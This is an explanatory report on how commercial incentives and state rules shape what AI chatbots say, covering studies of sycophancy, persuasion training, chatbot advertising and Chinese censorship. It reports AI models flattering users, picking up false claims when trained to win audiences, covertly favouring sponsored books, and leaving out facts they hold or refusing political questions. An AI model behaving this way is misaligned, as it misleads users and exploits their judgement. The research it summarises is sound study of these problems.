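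Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts in which the forum had decided against the writer, so the human rate of siding with the writer is zero by design. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of the posts. A fair-minded reader might sometimes disagree with the forum, but is unlikely to do so half the time. The models included GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, so newer assistants may do better or worse.

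Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how flattering chatbots affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Half got a chatbot that endorsed their behaviour about as often as leading commercial models did, and the rest got one that didn't. Afterwards, people who had the flattering chatbot were more convinced than the others that they had been right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point.

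In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a quarrel where the Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and then read a single reply. The effects were larger, and they didn't depend on whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical. They also didn't depend on whether people were told that a person or an AI had written the reply, even though people trusted it less when they were told it came from an AI. Telling users that they are talking to a machine therefore doesn't seem to protect them from its flattery.

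One weakness of these experiments is that the other chatbot disapproved of what people had done, so part of the gap may come from criticism making them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because readers often took neutral replies as agreement. In the live experiment, the researchers also heard only one side of each quarrel, and some participants may have been right not to apologize.

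Even so, the results matter for reflection, because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is often what someone needs to hear before she changes her mind. Participants also described flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People reasonably give more weight to advice they think is impartial, and participants who considered the chatbot more objective were indeed more affected. If someone would discount the advice once she knew how readily the chatbot agrees with people, it has exploited her judgement instead of informing it.

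Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, and in the live experiment they were 13 per cent more inclined to return to the chatbot with similar questions. OpenAI withdrew its update quickly, so Cheng and colleagues go too far in concluding that companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. Participants also gave these ratings after a single conversation, and the appeal of a flattering chatbot might fade over time, as most of a warm chatbot's extra appeal did in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial.

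### Training a model to win customers

Businesses can also train AI models to win over their own customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated three kinds of competition, in which models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates or social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions. Another AI model then played 20 people with different personalities, who said what they thought of each version and picked one. El and Zou trained the first model to write more like the winning versions. In one of their two methods, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

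They used two small models, Qwen and Llama. After training, each competed against its original version, so a win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement. A separate AI model checked the messages for falsehoods. The results for the method that used the audience's comments were:

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
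| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

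El and Zou describe these results in relative terms, which makes them sound more dramatic. They write in their summary that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, but those two numbers come from different training methods. The 14 per cent is Llama's increase from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent in the table, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The largest increase, Qwen's on social media, is more worrying because false posts nearly tripled.

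It isn't clear that lying made the models more successful. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. Audiences may reward invention or clarity, depending on the model and the task. The simulation also omits what happens after a sale. A real customer can return a watch case that isn't silicone and leave a bad review, and American law prohibits deceptive sales practices.

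The training made Llama's sales pitches more appealing to real people as well as simulated customers. In El and Zou's 925 comparisons, real people preferred the trained model's version 56 per cent of the time. A business could therefore improve its pitches cheaply by training a model on simulated customers. It would also have to check the pitches for new falsehoods, an expense that a less careful competitor could skip.

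### How advertising works in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and later announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand (OpenAI, 2026). According to AI News, only logged-in adults on the free and Go plans saw advertisements at launch. The Plus, Pro, business and education plans had none.

ChatGPT's ads appear below its answers. OpenAI chooses them based on the subject of the conversation, what the user seems to want, and the content of the ad. Advertisers can also describe the conversations, topics or keywords that suit their products. When several ads qualify, their relevance and the advertisers' bids help determine which one appears first. VPN Central's *OpenAI’s public pages still show ChatGPT ads as a U.S. test* reports that if a user has left personalization on, the system can also use past chats and the facts about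 the user stored in ChatGPT's memory.

OpenAI promises not to share conversations with advertisers, who receive only totals such as views and clicks, according to Search Engine Land. The promise protects privacy, but OpenAI can still use conversations to choose which ads people see. If a woman asks for a marathon training plan, OpenAI's system can show her an ad for running shoes without the shoe company reading her request. A person's conversations may reveal more about what they want, and why, than their clicks do.

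OpenAI also promises that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers. It reports that the ads have so far had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, and that few people dismiss the ads. These results are weak evidence that the answers are independent, because people may trust a biased answer as much as a fair one if they can't see the bias. To check the promise, someone, preferably outside the company, would need to compare answers to the same questions with and without advertising.

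### What if the answer is the advertisement?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined chatbots that recommended books, some of which were sponsored. When the chatbots weren't told to persuade, they described sponsored books and other books in the same way. When they were told to persuade, they used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others, and presented sponsored books as suited to that particular user 65 percentage points more often.

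The chatbots also made competing books look worse. They added warnings and reservations 55 percentage points more often and described many of these books in a perfunctory way. A reader would find this hard to detect, because a friend who knows books well also praises some and hesitates over others, and no single description would reveal that somebody had paid for the difference.

The bias came from the instruction to persuade, since sponsorship alone didn't produce it. A company can therefore accept advertising and keep its recommendations fair. But it could start promoting sponsors without retraining its model or changing how the product looks, so users have to rely on its promise not to.

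AI assistants would have many opportunities to advertise in ordinary conversations. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a chatbot that works products into its answers, using 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. The chatbot mentioned a product or brand in 433 of its answers. Such answers have a small "Sponsored" link in the corner, which users can click to see which products the chatbot has advertised. Someone who doesn't click knows at most that the answer contains advertising, and has to guess which sentences to distrust.

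Labels may also be less effective than people expect. Flattery influenced Cheng and colleagues' participants no less when they believed that an AI had written it. However, knowing that a company paid for a recommendation is a better reason to doubt it than knowing that a machine wrote it, so labels may make paid recommendations easier to resist.

### How persuasive is AI?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. The researchers recruited 6,923 people for 18,978 text conversations. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated their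 agreement again.

Compared with a chat about something unrelated, ordinary members of the public moved opinions by an extra 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3, and AI models by about 13. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent around eight hours on paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. Many practised against the AI that had beaten them and returned for a second round, but lost again.

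Speed and volume seem to explain most of the gap. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also reduced its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims persuaded more.

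Much of AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from giving people more reasons than a human has time to type, which complicates the fear that AI will mainly sway people by finding their personal weaknesses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which factual detail mattered more than tailoring a message to the individual. The evidence on tailoring is mixed, since one of those studies found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

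Giving people reasons is an honest way to persuade them, and respects their autonomy, when the reasons are true. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their conversation partner of making things up. A rapid stream of facts may also leave people little time to think of objections. They can feel well informed after such a conversation without having been able to judge what they heard.

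In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21 pence on average compared with an unrelated chat. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased them by about 7 pence.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. One conversation therefore changes people's lasting views only slightly. But many people talk to an assistant every day, and nobody has shown whether repeated persuasion accumulates or whether people learn to ignore it.

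These experiments measure what AI can do when researchers tell it to persuade. They provide no evidence that AI companies use it this way on their customers. The participants had volunteered for paid studies and spent about 14 minutes discussing an assigned topic. Someone who asked for a recipe would probably notice and resent a lecture on immigration policy. A company that secretly slanted its answers would also risk exposure by employees and outside researchers.

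An AI company can also profit from persuasion by selling it to customers, whatever it promises its own users. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Because the company decides which positions its models will argue for, it could have considerable influence over other people's campaigns.

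### Does American AI depend on attention?

The objection to an American-led transition assumes that firms earn money from people's attention and dependence. Whether this is true of AI companies depends on who pays them. Each reply costs a company money to compute, so heavy use can lose money as well as make it.

Suppose an answer costs 1 cent. A subscriber pays $20 a month however much she uses the assistant. A free user sees ads that bring in an average of 2 cents per message, and a business customer pays 3 cents per message. These figures are invented, but they show how each arrangement treats long use:

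| Who pays | Monthly profit from 300 messages | Monthly profit from 1,500 messages |
|---|---|---|
| A subscriber | $17 | $5 |
| Advertisers | $3 | $15 |
| A business customer | $6 | $30 |

A flat subscription gives a company much less reason to waste people's time, because longer use raises its costs but not its revenue. But it still has a reason to please subscribers, because those who rarely use a product tend to cancel. Good answers can help keep them, but so can flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering advice more highly and were more inclined to come back for it.

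Business customers who pay per message reward use the most in this example, but they also have the best reasons to resist waste. An employer sees the bill, can check whether the work is any good, and gains nothing when an assistant praises her staff's bad ideas. This protects the business that pays, but may not protect the people it uses AI on. A shop that buys an AI salesman wants it to sell, and El and Zou's experiment suggests how the AI might learn to exaggerate.

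Advertising is closest to the business model of social media, since more messages can mean more ads. But an OpenAI spokesperson told AdExchanger that ChatGPT shows ads only when they are relevant, not at a set frequency. A ten-minute conversation about choosing a washing machine could then earn OpenAI more than a three-hour one about a divorce. An assistant that maximized advertising revenue might therefore steer people towards shopping rather than keep them online for as long as possible. OpenAI might later extend ads to more personal subjects, as AdExchanger expects.

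Companies can combine these arrangements. OpenAI sells subscriptions and business plans as well as advertising. Google and Meta already earn most of their revenue from ads, so running an assistant could be worthwhile for them even if it only helped their existing advertising business. A company that sells mainly to businesses has much less reason to prolong users' conversations, so not all of the American industry depends on holding people's attention.

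However, an assistant without advertising doesn't necessarily give independent advice. OpenAI released its sycophantic update more than nine months before it began testing ads in ChatGPT. The company was trying to build a product that people liked, as almost any business would, and seeking users' approval was enough to make the model sycophantic.

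## How do states control what AI says, and how far does it change beliefs?

An American AI company mainly has to please its customers, while a Chinese one must also satisfy the government about what its model says. Chinese rules apply from when the company picks training data to when a user types a question.

### China's rules for chatbots

The main regulation is China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. It covers services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that companies and universities only develop or use internally. Providers and users must uphold the "core socialist values", 12 official ideals that include patriotism, harmony, and democracy and freedom as the Communist Party understands them.

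The measures also ban content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. Many countries have rules against some of the other content the measures ban, such as the promotion of terrorism. But the ban on harming the nation's image is very broad, since almost any accurate report of official wrongdoing could harm it.

In China, a company must pass a security assessment and file its service with the authorities before launch if the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this "dual filing" because the company files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. The CAC (2026) counted 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026, including a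 humanlike chatbot, a type of service with its own rules. Another 955 applications had registered locally because they run on a model that someone else had already filed.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what companies should check. It has applied since November 2025, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, translates it into English. The standard lists 31 risks, ranging from subversion and separatism to age discrimination and copyright infringement. A company deals with them in stages:

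1. It samples each website or dataset before collecting anything. If more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", it can't use that source. It repeats the check after collection.
2. It filters all the remaining training data, using keywords, automatic classifiers or human reviewers.
3. It tests the model with questions designed to produce forbidden content. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.
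4. It tests when the model refuses. The model must decline at least 95 per cent of the questions in one set and no more than 5 per cent in another.
5. Once the service is running, it screens what people type, and suspends service to those who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

The rule against refusing too often covers questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't comply by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. The chatbot has to discuss these subjects without saying anything forbidden, which rewards fluent official answers over refusals.

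It is unclear how closely companies follow the standard. The catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists it as recommended rather than mandatory, and CSET (2025) doubts that companies rushing to release new models will follow all such guidelines. But the standard is meant to support the filing process, so a company that wants to launch has a reason to meet it. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek also helped draft it.

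The CAC also checks services after launch. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the CAC's report on a 2025 campaign in which one company tightened its collection of web data and others improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. According to the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, the regulator took action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign. These campaigns have other targets too, so the total doesn't measure political censorship, but it suggests that the regulator will act against companies that ignore it.

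### Refusals, omissions and slanted answers

A chatbot can refuse a political question, answer it but leave out the important facts, or give an answer that promotes the government's view. Refusals are the easiest for researchers to count and for users to notice.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, putting each question in 100 separate conversations. They took the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, human rights reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused far more often:

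| Model | Country | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five Llama and GPT models | United States | 0–2.8% |

Chinese models might differ from American ones because they learn from different text or serve customers with different tastes. Pan and Xu found that asking in English reduced refusals, but by much less than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap was smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that Chinese models aren't simply weaker or more cautious about everything.

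Of the four Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least and was the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and it came out of a university. Pan and Xu say their study can't establish the cause.

Other researchers report much lower refusal rates. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek blocked only 12 of 646 sensitive topics, but this counts only error messages and empty replies, whereas Pan and Xu also counted short apologies. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that DeepSeek refused 2.5 per cent of requests in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese, across many social issues besides Chinese politics. DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on Chinese sensitive topics. A model's "censorship rate" is therefore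 hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked and what counted as censorship.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which compares how models answer questions about political figures, notes that a model sometimes refuses because it lacks information about the person, not because of censorship. But DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about people from elsewhere, although one would expect Chinese models to have the most information about Chinese politicians.

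#### Leaving things out

When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model's answer left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. The answer described the government as managing the internet according to law to create a clean space for the public. Another model's answer described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

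It is hard to know whether a model omits a fact because of censorship or because it never learned it. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, which are also Chinese, fell within the American range at about 8 per cent.

DeepSeek's R1 model is a better test because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Information Suppression* compared R1's reasoning with its final answers and found sensitive material in the reasoning that the answers left out or reworded. R1 evidently had that material, so a lack of information can't explain the omissions.

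#### Slanted answers

Slanted answers are the hardest kind of censorship to notice. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 21,708 responses from nine models that can interpret photographs, seven of them Chinese, one French and one American. The researchers showed the models politically sensitive pictures or, in some tests, only named a subject. They counted an answer as slanted if it promoted the Chinese government's account over the documented facts, for example by describing a detention facility in Xinjiang as a "vocational skills education and training center".

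Chinese models gave slanted answers 12.9 per cent of the time, compared with 4.0 per cent for the two Western models. The language of the question mattered about as much. Chinese models gave slanted answers 18.7 per cent of the time in Chinese and 7.1 per cent in English. The Western models' rate in Chinese was 6.4 per cent, so someone who asks a Western model in Chinese may get almost as much official framing as someone who asks a Chinese model in English.

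The most striking result comes from four successive versions of Qwen:

| Version | Refusals | Slanted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

This is roughly what we would expect from a standard that penalizes both forbidden answers and unnecessary refusals. But Yang and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and the versions also differ in size and design. The newer versions' answers are also about four times as long, which leaves more room for slanted statements.

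The size of the gap between Chinese and Western models is also uncertain. Of the two American AI models that judged the answers, one found slant 3.2 times as common in the Chinese models and the other 1.6 times, close to the ratio from human experts who rated a sample. With only two Western models in the comparison, the gap wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence that models slant more when answering in Chinese is much stronger, since both judges found this in all nine models.

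### What remains when a model leaves China?

Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. A company in Berlin that does this avoids the filters in the Chinese app, and nobody reports its users to the CAC. But it still gets whatever the developer trained into the model.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes research showing that DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, censors by refusing to answer, and that these refusals persist across languages and carry over to smaller models trained on its output. The nine models Yang and colleagues studied were also open-weight, so the slant in their answers didn't come from a filter in an app.

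The amount of censorship varies between models. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in R1, reports that QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, clearly refused only 13 of the same 10,030 sensitive prompts. That count would miss answers that left out important facts.

Models often retain censored knowledge. According to *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Qwen3 usually writes falsehoods about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang, but occasionally answers the same question truthfully. The model must therefore contain the facts, and a user who can retrain it may be able to bring them out.

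In February 2025, the American company Perplexity tried to remove the censorship from R1. It identified about 300 topics that China censors, retrained the model to answer questions about them, and released it as R1 1776. In the company's own tests, the new model answered freely and reasoned as well as before. But Can Rager and colleagues reported in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) that a version of a Perplexity model compressed to use less memory again gave refusals in line with the Party's position. Retraining had suppressed the censorship without fully removing it. People outside China can still try to retrain models this way and publish the results, but a company that offered R1 1776 to the public in Beijing would be breaking the law.

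Chinese censorship can also influence models that no Chinese company helped build. Censors have removed a great deal from the Chinese-language internet, and state media supply much of what remains, so a model trained on Chinese web text learns partly from state media. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports evidence of censorship bias in every model tested. Fortune (2026) describes research that found Chinese propaganda in an open dataset used to train language models, but adds that nobody has shown that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. A Chinese speaker in Vancouver could therefore encounter Beijing's framing in an American chatbot without either the Chinese or the American government intending it.

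### Do censorship and propaganda change what people believe?

These audits measure what models write, but not what users believed afterwards. The effect on beliefs matters more as use grows. More than 700 million people in China used generative AI by June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026), and asking questions is the main use. The best evidence about beliefs comes from older research on schools, news and social media.

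#### New textbooks

Students spend years in school and can't easily avoid what it teaches, so schools are a good place to look for an effect of state messaging on beliefs. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), the economist Davide Cantoni and colleagues studied a reform of China's high school curriculum that introduced new politics textbooks. The government had stated what it wanted students to think. Provinces introduced the books in different years between 2004 and 2010, so students of about the same age had studied from different books depending on where they lived.

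The researchers surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. Those who had studied the new curriculum trusted government officials more, were more likely to think of China as democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had wanted. But the curriculum didn't bring students' views on the environment or ethnic minorities into line with the government's aims.

Some students may have learned which answers were safe without changing their minds. The students were also unusually successful at school, so they may have absorbed more from their textbooks than most teenagers. Still, the study shows that a state can move political attitudes in the direction it chooses, though it doesn't always succeed.

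#### Free access to the internet

Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested the effect of removing censorship in *The Impact of Media Censorship: 1984 or Brave New World?* (2019). Over 18 months from late 2015, they followed about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing and gave a randomly chosen group free access to a tool that bypasses the Great Firewall. If censorship worked mainly by blocking news that people already wanted to read, the students given access should have quickly started reading foreign news sites.

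Nearly half of the students given free access to the tool never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news. Access alone had no noticeable effect on what students knew or believed about politics.

The economists gave other students the tool and, for about four months, sent them quizzes with cash prizes. The answers were in stories on blocked news sites such as the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students began to read the sites and kept reading after the prizes stopped. They learned about events that the censors had hidden, trusted the government less, became more pessimistic about the economy and were more willing to pay for access.

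The answer to the title's question is therefore mixed. The students who ignored their free access look like Huxley's citizens, who don't need to be stopped from reading because they don't want to read. But a few months of reading was enough to make the students interested. They may have ignored foreign news because they had never had a chance to learn its value to them.

This experiment comes close to the evidence needed to judge autonomy. Students who had tried uncensored news went on choosing it, which suggests that censorship had kept them from something they would endorse. Habit could also explain this, since people who were paid to cut down on social media kept using it less after the payments ended. But habit is a less complete explanation because the students were also willing to pay for uncensored news. The experiment also shows that encouragement can change political beliefs, and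 a sceptic could question whether American newspapers are a neutral source. The best reply is that the students could still read the Chinese press, so they had more to compare.

Students told their roommates little of what they learned. Censorship can therefore survive even if some people get around it, as long as most don't care to.

#### Changing the subject

The Chinese government also influences what people see by adding posts of its own. In a 2017 study, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts analysed leaked emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in southern China. The emails contained tens of thousands of social media posts that government workers had written while posing as ordinary people. The researchers estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million such posts a year nationwide.

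These writers mostly avoided controversy and praised China, its history and its heroes, although many observers had assumed that they argued with critics. Their posts came in bursts, often when protests seemed likely. King and colleagues concluded that the aim was to change the subject. This fits their 2013 finding that censors left much criticism of the government online but removed posts that might bring people together to act.

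The estimate of 448 million extrapolates from one district, so the true number could be quite different. The study shows what the government did but not whether it worked, because the emails can't show what readers would have discussed otherwise.

### Control by inconvenience

In *Censored* (2018), Roberts distinguishes fear from two other methods of control, friction and flooding. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to get. Someone in Shanghai who wants to read a blocked site may need to find a working VPN, pay for it and put up with a slow connection. Flooding surrounds information with so much other material that people miss it. Neither method requires the reader to be afraid or even to know that anything is missing.

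Friction works badly when it interrupts something people already enjoy. Roberts and William Hobbs studied what happened when China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Many users got VPNs to keep using it, and then visited other blocked sites, including political ones. Many of them might never have visited those sites if Instagram had not been blocked.

A chatbot can add friction without seeming to, because a smooth answer gives users no reason to look elsewhere, whereas a search that returns nothing may prompt them to. Pan and Xu similarly argue that any reply makes censorship less obvious, and they expect this to matter most for people who know little about a topic. If Chen and Yang are right that low demand for uncensored information protects the censorship system, a chatbot that satisfies people's curiosity with an official account could keep that demand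 low.

Much Chinese control also works by occupying people's attention or by making them slightly less likely to choose a less convenient option, which weakens the contrast between Chinese repression and American entertainment. A student in Beijing who never opens a blocked newspaper and a student in Boston who watches videos until one in the morning may both be missing something they would value, without feeling coerced.

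State and commercial influence have different aims. The Chinese government steers people away from certain subjects, especially those that might lead to organized opposition. An engagement-based feed has no such target. Twitter's algorithm amplified angry political posts even though users rated its political selection lower, which is almost the reverse of what Chinese propagandists try to do. Commercial influence may therefore leave people distracted or angry about politics without leading most of them to the same views.

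### What repression adds

Friction is most effective when it is backed by force. Repression has two features with no commercial equivalent, and the first is punishment for dissent. Liu Xiaobo called for an end to one-party rule and died in custody in 2017. Under the 2023 measures, a company that finds someone using its chatbot for illegal activities, which can include inciting subversion, must keep records and report to the authorities. The government needs to punish only a few people to make others careful about what they type.

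Fear also harms reflection among people who never break a rule. If colleagues who doubt an official account all keep quiet, each may wrongly conclude that no one else doubts it. Each can still think privately, but without the objections and encouragement that the others would have offered. A chatbot that reports its users would not be a safe place to discuss these doubts either.

Second, the state removes lawful alternatives. China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, and the measures let the authorities act against any foreign service that breaks their rules. Every chatbot that a Chinese company offers to the public must follow the same limits, so users can't avoid them by switching. Even if a million people wanted a chatbot that discussed the 1989 Tiananmen protests honestly, no company could legally sell them one.

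An American who dislikes how a chatbot affects her can delete it, run a different model at home, sue the company or campaign against it. These options may be weaker than they sound. Students who would rather nobody used TikTok still use it because their friends do, and people who haven't noticed an influence won't try to escape it. But once she has thought about it and wants something else, the law allows her to pursue it. In China the law often prevents this, and HRIC (2026), a human rights group, reports that the state increasingly builds political requirements into AI systems themselves.

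### American pressure on AI companies

The American government also tries to influence what AI says. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". One of the order's examples of bias is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, which resembles a 2024 failure of Google's Gemini.

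The order's idea of neutrality is political. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI and lists ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias, but it doesn't list similar ideas from the right. A company that wants government business could reasonably conclude that a left-leaning model will cause it more trouble than a right-leaning one.

But the order applies to what the government buys. It says the federal government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and it lets companies meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as their instructions to the model. A company that breaks its contract can lose it and have to pay for removing the model, though it can still sell the same model to everyone else.

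| | China's 2023 measures | The American order of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Companies offering generative AI to the mainland public | Companies selling language models to federal agencies |
| When it applies | Before launch and throughout the service | When an agency buys or uses a model |
| Penalty for the company | Warnings, suspension of the service and, for crimes, prosecution | Loss of the contract and some costs |
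| Duty to report users | Yes, for illegal activities | No |
| What the public can lawfully use instead | Other services that follow the same rules | Models that ignore the order |

Procurement rules can still affect the public, because training a large model is expensive and a company may prefer to sell the same one to agencies and ordinary customers. If, to protect a government contract, the company makes that model more cautious about race, its ordinary customers get the more cautious model too. Researchers could look for this effect by asking the same questions of models released before and after the order.

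Officials have also pressured companies over products sold to the public. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, complaining that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. A year later, Merits & Tree reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had published a draft policy statement on the manipulation of AI outputs. The commission's authority covers ordinary commercial products, so this could reach much further than a purchasing rule. Officials who decide which answers are deceptive could also use that power against opinions they dislike.

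American companies can challenge government pressure in court. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials can't coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. It is less clear how far the Constitution protects a chatbot's answers. In a 2025 case over a teenager's death, a federal judge declined at an early stage to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. A company that depends on government contracts may also give in without suing, and the public might never find out.

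Outside tests have so far found little sign of American political censorship on the Chinese scale, but researchers haven't looked very hard for it. Pan and Xu asked only about China, a subject on which American companies have little to fear from Washington. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* covers political figures from several regions and found that Russian chatbots refused very often in Russian, with no clear equivalent for American models in English. A model could pass that test and still slant its answers on the subjects American officials care about.

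## Can competition and regulation curb engagement-driven AI in America and China?

Americans unhappy with a feed or a chatbot can leave it, pay for an ad-free version, or sometimes choose a different ranking. If enough people did so, companies would lose money by selling things their customers later regret. But people first have to notice a problem, and they need a better alternative.

### Leaving, paying and choosing another ranking

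Habit makes any product harder to leave, but students also stay on TikTok and Instagram because their peers do, which creates a collective trap. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) attributes social media's hold on people to these network effects.

Chatbots are easier to leave in this respect. If the student who watches videos past her bedtime stops using ChatGPT, her friends can still reach her as before. But she would lose whatever the chatbot has stored about her, and a rival would start with none of that information. The loss would matter a lot if she had confided in the chatbot for two years, though hardly at all if she had only used it to check her spelling.

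Many Chinese users discovered this in July 2026, when several large companies shut down their companion features. Fu's *'I still miss him'* (2026) reports that Li Linlin, who is 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend. Some users tried to revive their partners by uploading old chats to other apps, but IBTimes UK's *'He Really Is Like My Family, Like My Lover'* reports that they couldn't transfer the personalities that had developed over months or years. A company that holds such a history can let its product get somewhat worse without losing a user like Li.

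A flat subscription for an assistant removes most of the company's reason to prolong conversations, but not its reason to flatter users. In the two-selves model, payment could also improve feeds, though it often won't. A feed that never hooked the student would cut her session from five videos to two and raise her benefit from 1 to 4. If each video carries one ad worth 2 cents, the company would lose 6 cents in ad revenue per session. She would probably pay more than that to get her sleep back, so both sides could gain from a deal.

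However, a subscription that only removes the ads would still leave her watching five videos. She would need to buy a different ranking and trust that the company had changed it. Her friends might also keep sending her videos from the old ranking.

Some platforms let users change the ranking for free. X has a chronological feed, but most participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had kept the algorithmic default, and switching it off later may not undo its influence. A chatbot has no obvious neutral setting like chronological order, because it has to compose an answer and somebody has to decide how agreeable it will be.

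These remedies also work badly when people can't judge quality. A driver soon learns that her navigation app has sent her the wrong way, but someone who takes bad advice about her marriage may not find out for years, if ever. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred flattering advice, so a company that made its chatbot less flattering could lose customers to its competitors.

### Can anyone check a company's promises?

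AI companies could compete for users by promising not to maximize engagement, if users had reason to believe them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it doesn't want ChatGPT to become a social media time sink* reports that OpenAI is designing ChatGPT to help people solve problems instead of maximizing engagement or clicks. OpenAI planned to prompt users to take breaks during long sessions and to have ChatGPT help them think through questions about a breakup without telling them what to do.

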